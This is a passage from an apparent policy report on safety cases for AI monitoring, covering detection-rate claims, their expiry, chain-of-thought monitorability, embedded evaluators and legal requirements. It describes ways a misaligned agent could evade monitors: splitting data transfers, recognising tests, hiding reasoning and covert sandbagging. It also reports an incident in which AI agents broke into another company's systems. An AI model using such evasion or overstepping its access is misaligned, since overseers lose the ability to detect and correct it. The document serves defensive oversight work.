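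Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", to make authors look for danger rather than argue for safety. A new name probably won't change much by itself. It would help more if a company wrote down, before testing, which results would make it withdraw the claim. If staff can't think of any such result, the tests aren't really testing the claim.

### What an AI company can borrow

Unlike a crack or a faulty satellite, a capable AI agent might know how it is being monitored and wait to misbehave until doing so would cause the most harm, or do something similar. This difference matters much more for some of the methods above than for others.

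The most useful idea from crack inspection is to state the largest failure that the monitor could miss, and to make the rest of the system able to survive it. This means measuring the size of failures, and the Department of Defense handbook requires a size that engineers can measure unambiguously. For some AI failures, a company could count the megabytes an agent sends to an outside server or the files it deletes. Subtlety doesn't meet the requirement, because two reviewers could rank the same transcripts differently.

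Suppose a test shows with 95% confidence that the monitor flags at least 90% of unauthorised transfers of 100 megabytes or more. The company could then assume that an agent has secretly sent 100 megabytes, and ask what harm would follow. The monitor isn't good enough if the agent's most sensitive data is a 50-megabyte customer database, but it may be very useful if that data is a model whose files take up a million megabytes.

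But unlike a crack, an agent can split one large transfer into many small ones. The company would need to measure the total that an agent and its copies send over weeks, and to test the monitor on thefts deliberately spread out. Harms such as bad advice or subtle research sabotage may have no measure of size. A one-line change to a safety test could matter more than a thousand deleted files, so a monitor that catches conspicuous failures may miss the most harmful ones.

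The WAAS rule against averaging also suits AI monitoring, where it should be stricter. WAAS engineers can average over a dangerous condition only if nobody could predict or observe it. An AI agent can often observe its conditions, such as which tool it is using or whether it seems to be in a test. So if the monitor reads 95% of office work and no evaluations, the company should make a separate claim about each. A weakness that an agent could recognise and exploit also needs its own claim, even if it affects only 1% of traffic.

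IEC 61508's requirement to list failures before giving credit for detecting them is also worth copying. Weighting each failure by its rate is harder, because a company can count how often its agents delete the wrong files but not how often a misaligned model would attempt a catastrophe. Under the WAAS formula, a company that halved its estimate of the chance of an attempt could let its monitor miss twice the share of attempts. An optimistic view of the model would then lower the standard for the monitor, which is there in case that view is wrong. It is safer to set a minimum detection rate by assuming that an attempt will happen.

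WAAS engineers could also use physics. Storms in the upper atmosphere follow an 11-year solar cycle, so the engineers knew when to collect data on the worst conditions. Fracture analysts can calculate how quickly a crack of a given size will grow. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a misaligned model would behave, so any estimate of its rarest behaviour is much weaker than a WAAS figure, even if the calculation looks the same. The closest precedent for an adversary that adapts is the attacker that nuclear regulators specify for security exercises, and those exercises don't produce a failure rate.

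The nuclear industry's limit on credit may be the easiest idea to adopt in the near future, because it doesn't require an accurate estimate of the miss rate. Regulators could bar any safety case from claiming that a single AI monitor misses fewer than one in ten harmful acts, whatever its test scores, until there is good evidence that staged results predict real ones. The exact figure would be a judgement, as it is for reactor software. One in ten seems generous given what Anthropic's monitor missed in the April tests.

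A company that needed a lower figure would have to add a safeguard that works in a different way, as Sizewell B's designers did. A second language model would rarely qualify, but permissions that stop an agent from deleting the company's backups might qualify, because they would still work if every monitor missed the attempt.

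## When does a coverage claim expire, and who can check it?

A reactor's protection system may stay nearly the same for years after engineers test it, but an AI company can replace its model, its monitor and its agents' tools several times in one year. Any of these changes can put a test result out of date, so a claim about a monitor should come with an expiry condition, and outsiders need some way to check whether it still holds.

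### Changes that put a test out of date

| Change | What the company may no longer be able to claim |
|---|---|
| A new model under monitoring | Any detection rate, because the new model may fail differently or write its reasoning differently |
| A new monitor, or a new prompt for it | Rates and red-team results from the old version |
| Altered second-stage filters | The share of flagged cases that reach a reviewer |
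| New tools for the agents | That its list of failure classes is complete, and that a monitor reads what the tools do |
| New kinds of use | That its staged cases resemble real ones |

Filter changes are easy to overlook because the monitor's own detection rate stays the same. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts, and a filter change lowers the share the filter keeps from 80% to 60%. The share of harmful transcripts that reaches a reviewer falls from 72% to 54%, but the company can still truthfully report a 90% detection rate. Anthropic regularly changed its filters without measuring the effect, so its small test of them in April 2026 applies only to the version in use at the time.

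New tools can bring out behaviour that no test has shown. Anthropic's audit missed the model it had trained to write bugs. Anthropic noted that this model would have caused no harm in its current internal use, but that a new tool or scaffold (the software that runs an agent) could have triggered the behaviour. Longer tasks can also reduce coverage. In the April tests, the monitor caught a smaller share of one set of staged cases when they appeared in much longer transcripts.

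According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring*, the way a customer's software connects to the model determines whether OpenAI monitors a request and whether it can stop the agent. A routine update by the customer could therefore change the coverage, even if OpenAI changes neither the model nor the monitor.

Anthropic wrote that its April assessment does not automatically extend to similar later models, because small differences in training can change how a model behaves. It said it was "likely" to redo the analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result, which leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement at the time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) goes further and recommends that a safety case justify how long it remains valid and state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Google DeepMind's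 case depends on its model being poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation, but developers are working to improve some of these abilities because they make a model more useful. Claims about monitors that depend on a model's limits can likewise stop being true as models improve.

### When written reasoning stops being informative

Many monitors rely on the agent's chain of thought, so a claim about them also lapses if that reasoning no longer reveals what the agent is doing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR tests in which monitors caught 80% of cases on average when they could read the reasoning and 52% when they couldn't.

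Schulz proposes a safety case in two parts. The company first shows that the model can't do serious damage without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning it does write out. The written reasoning can be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, as long as the model needs it for dangerous tasks and the monitor can understand it. The case fails if a later model can do serious damage without writing out its reasoning, or can write it in a way that hides its meaning.

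*Monitoring Monitorability*, published by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2025, introduces a set of tests for tracking this. A model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. In some tests, the researchers add something such as a hint, and the monitor must tell whether it influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the model took or judge whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on the detection rate and the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly clears. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions, and models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length.

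OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and found a substantial decrease in how much the model's reasoning revealed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning that often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Other measurements moved in the same direction:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of about 1,000 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
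| Follows such an instruction (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A model that can avoid certain words in its reasoning on request might also be able to keep a plan out of its reasoning, but that doesn't mean it does. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it cautioned that the maths result may be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

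These results weaken the first part of Schulz's argument most. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems nearly nine times as long as its predecessor could, so a company would have to show again that the model can't do serious damage without written reasoning. The second part looks stronger, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. But Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging.

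Coverage claims about different failures can expire at different times. Astra's actions were easier to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors can recognise many highly destructive acts from actions alone. A claim about mass deletions might therefore still hold if the model's reasoning became unreadable, but a claim about sabotaged research probably wouldn't, since the reasoning may be the only evidence that a failure was deliberate rather than an honest mistake.

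OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed better alignment than before. It also wrote that it would not let monitoring degrade further "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The commitment is sensible, but OpenAI didn't say what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five indicators that companies should report every quarter or with each new model:

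- **Access:** whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the model's architecture.
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the reasoning reflects how the model really reached its answer, measured with several tests because no single one catches every kind of mismatch.
- **Detection:** the share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor.
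- **Uplift:** how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than without it.

Davies and Bearman compared these five indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish. All three companies fully reported uplift and partly reported the other four. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, which makes the indicators harder to game but the companies harder to compare. They also want companies to say how the monitor they tested differs from the one in production. This may be the most useful disclosure for a safety case, because a result from a different setup may never have applied to the production one.

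*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers an automated way to score whether people can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. The paper calls the second property "coverage", which is another meaning of the word. It presents the scores as a complement to adversarial testing, because a model that reasons openly by default may still be able to hide something when it tries.

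### Giving each claim an expiry condition

Engineers call a safety case dynamic if they keep checking and updating it while the system is in use. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015, and Cârlan and colleagues adapted it for frontier AI in 2024. Staff regularly measure an indicator for each important claim, and crossing a set threshold triggers a review.

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires indicators of this kind. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that under the standard, a claim is false once its indicator crosses the threshold, but it can also be false while the indicator looks normal. The standard also requires companies to track early signs of trouble, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly, as well as events such as crashes.

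In this invented example, a company tests its monitoring of unauthorised deletions and finds that 95% of staged cases reach a reviewer. It cautiously claims 85%, and sets these triggers:

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of staged deletions reach a reviewer | 100 newly written cases sent through the live system each week | Ten or more don't reach a reviewer |
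| The monitor reads every action that can change shared systems | Actions in the systems' own logs, compared with actions the monitor read | Any unexplained difference |
| The agent's reasoning helps the monitor | Detection rate with the reasoning, minus the rate without it | The gap falls by half |
| The tests describe the current system | Versions of the model, monitor, filters and tools | Any version differs from the tested one |

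If the true miss rate is still 5%, ten or more cases will fail to reach a reviewer in about 3% of weeks, causing a false alarm about once every eight months. If the miss rate has risen to 15%, the most the claim allows, the trigger will fire in about 94% of weeks. With a smaller test of 20 cases a week and a trigger of three misses, the company would overlook the same rise in about 40% of weeks.

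When a trigger fires, the company should stop relying on the claim until staff have found the cause and repeated the test. In the meantime, it could take away the agents' permission to delete shared data. Staff don't have to redo the whole safety case after every update. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes software for automated driving that identifies which parts of a safety case an update affects and re-runs only those. In the example, a filter change would require a new test of the first claim but not the second, while a new model would affect most of the table.

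Indicators can fail too. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for harm that occurs while no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. If a real unauthorised deletion happened while every number in the table looked normal, the company would need better indicators as well as a repair. A model that behaves differently in staged cases could also keep the numbers normal, so tracking them works best for detecting changes in the monitoring system.

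### What published figures can show

To let outsiders judge offline monitoring, GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
2. report the share of staged attacks that reach human review
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make staged attacks resemble the real attacks they are supposed to represent.

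With the first four, an outsider could roughly estimate the end-to-end detection rate and judge whether detection comes soon enough to limit the harm. The second and third figures are informative only if the company follows the fifth recommendation, which is the hardest for an outsider to check.

The list doesn't mention dates or versions, so a company could follow all five recommendations and still publish figures for a system it no longer uses. A published detection rate should have a timestamp and automatic links to earlier versions, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for evidence about AI systems that keep changing.

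Even careful outsiders can check only part of a safety case from public documents. Six people spent about four person-months on the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case. They found substantial weaknesses in its argument, but couldn't establish whether Google had used the case when deciding to deploy the model. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

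### Evaluators inside the companies

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. They propose three groups of checks on monitors:

| Subject | What evaluators could do |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Send agent activity through the live system to see whether a monitor reads it, and review the rules that assign traffic to stronger or weaker monitors |
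| Accuracy | Red-team the live monitor, and check the detection and false alarm rates the company reports |
| Escalation and review | Count the flags that later filters discard, and use records of past incidents to see whether review came in time |

The checks on escalation and review would fill the largest gap in Anthropic's published evidence. METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in the spring covered most of the proposed checks on coverage and accuracy, but the published account doesn't mention escalation or review.

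An evaluator's findings also go out of date as the monitoring changes. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. This would take a lot of work. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, a gap they would have had trouble discovering from a summary written by OpenAI.

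Both companies have since agreed to longer arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

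These terms are a clear improvement for METR, whose critical review of Anthropic's August report was done under rules that let Anthropic block publication. The remaining limits still matter. An evaluator allowed to examine only coding agents is unlikely to find a forgotten system elsewhere. Delays are a particular problem for claims about monitors, because a report published three months late may describe a model and filters that the company has already replaced. A short delay is reasonable while the company fixes a serious weakness, but it should have a fixed end, and the evaluator should be free to say immediately that it has found a problem, even if it has to publish the details later.

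Access to the monitor may not be enough if the evaluators know too little about the model. Whether a model needs written reasoning for difficult tasks depends partly on its architecture. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such information could easily leak.

### Secrecy and verification

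Details that help outsiders judge a monitor can also help a model or an attacker avoid it. If Anthropic published the exact rules for choosing which transcripts a monitor reads, a later model could learn them in training, and a true claim about the monitor could become false.

This is a good reason to withhold how a monitor works and where it fails, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often it works. A misaligned model would gain little from knowing how many staged cases a test included, when the test took place, or what share of the cases reached a reviewer. Gaps in traffic coverage are harder to disclose, because a reviewer needs a list of the places that no monitor reads, but an agent could use the same list to choose where to misbehave. The company could give the full list to embedded evaluators, then publish the overall share of traffic that monitors read, along with the evaluators'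 opinion of how risky the unread traffic is.

Companies may also be tempted to redact findings because they are embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. Readers would then know whether something important was missing without learning what it was. Evaluators could also leak secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. US law already makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised.

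A claim that depends on secrecy should expire if details of the monitor's weaknesses turn up in files that agents can read or in a later model's training data. The company can search for such leaks, but it can't be sure of finding every copy. A monitor that still works when the agent knows all about it supports a stronger claim, and the company can describe it more openly.

### What the law requires

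Three American states and the EU have rules that could bring in outside checks:

| Law or code | Requirements most relevant to monitors |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of risk assessments of internal AI use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
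| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a framework that explains how the company uses third parties to assess its safeguards, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations, if the company has signed the code |

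None of these requirements sets a minimum detection rate for a monitor, a number of test cases or a date by which the company must repeat a test. California's three-month schedule comes closest to an expiry date, but it applies to summaries of risk assessments sent to a state office. The rules on incidents are also a limited check on monitors, because a company can report only the incidents it knows about, so one with a poor monitor might report fewer than one with a good monitor.

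The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's requirements, including those on its framework. If a company's framework commits it only to monitoring its agents, an auditor could confirm that it does so without learning whether the monitor catches anything. The audit would be much more useful if the framework named the indicators, the thresholds and the changes that require a new test.
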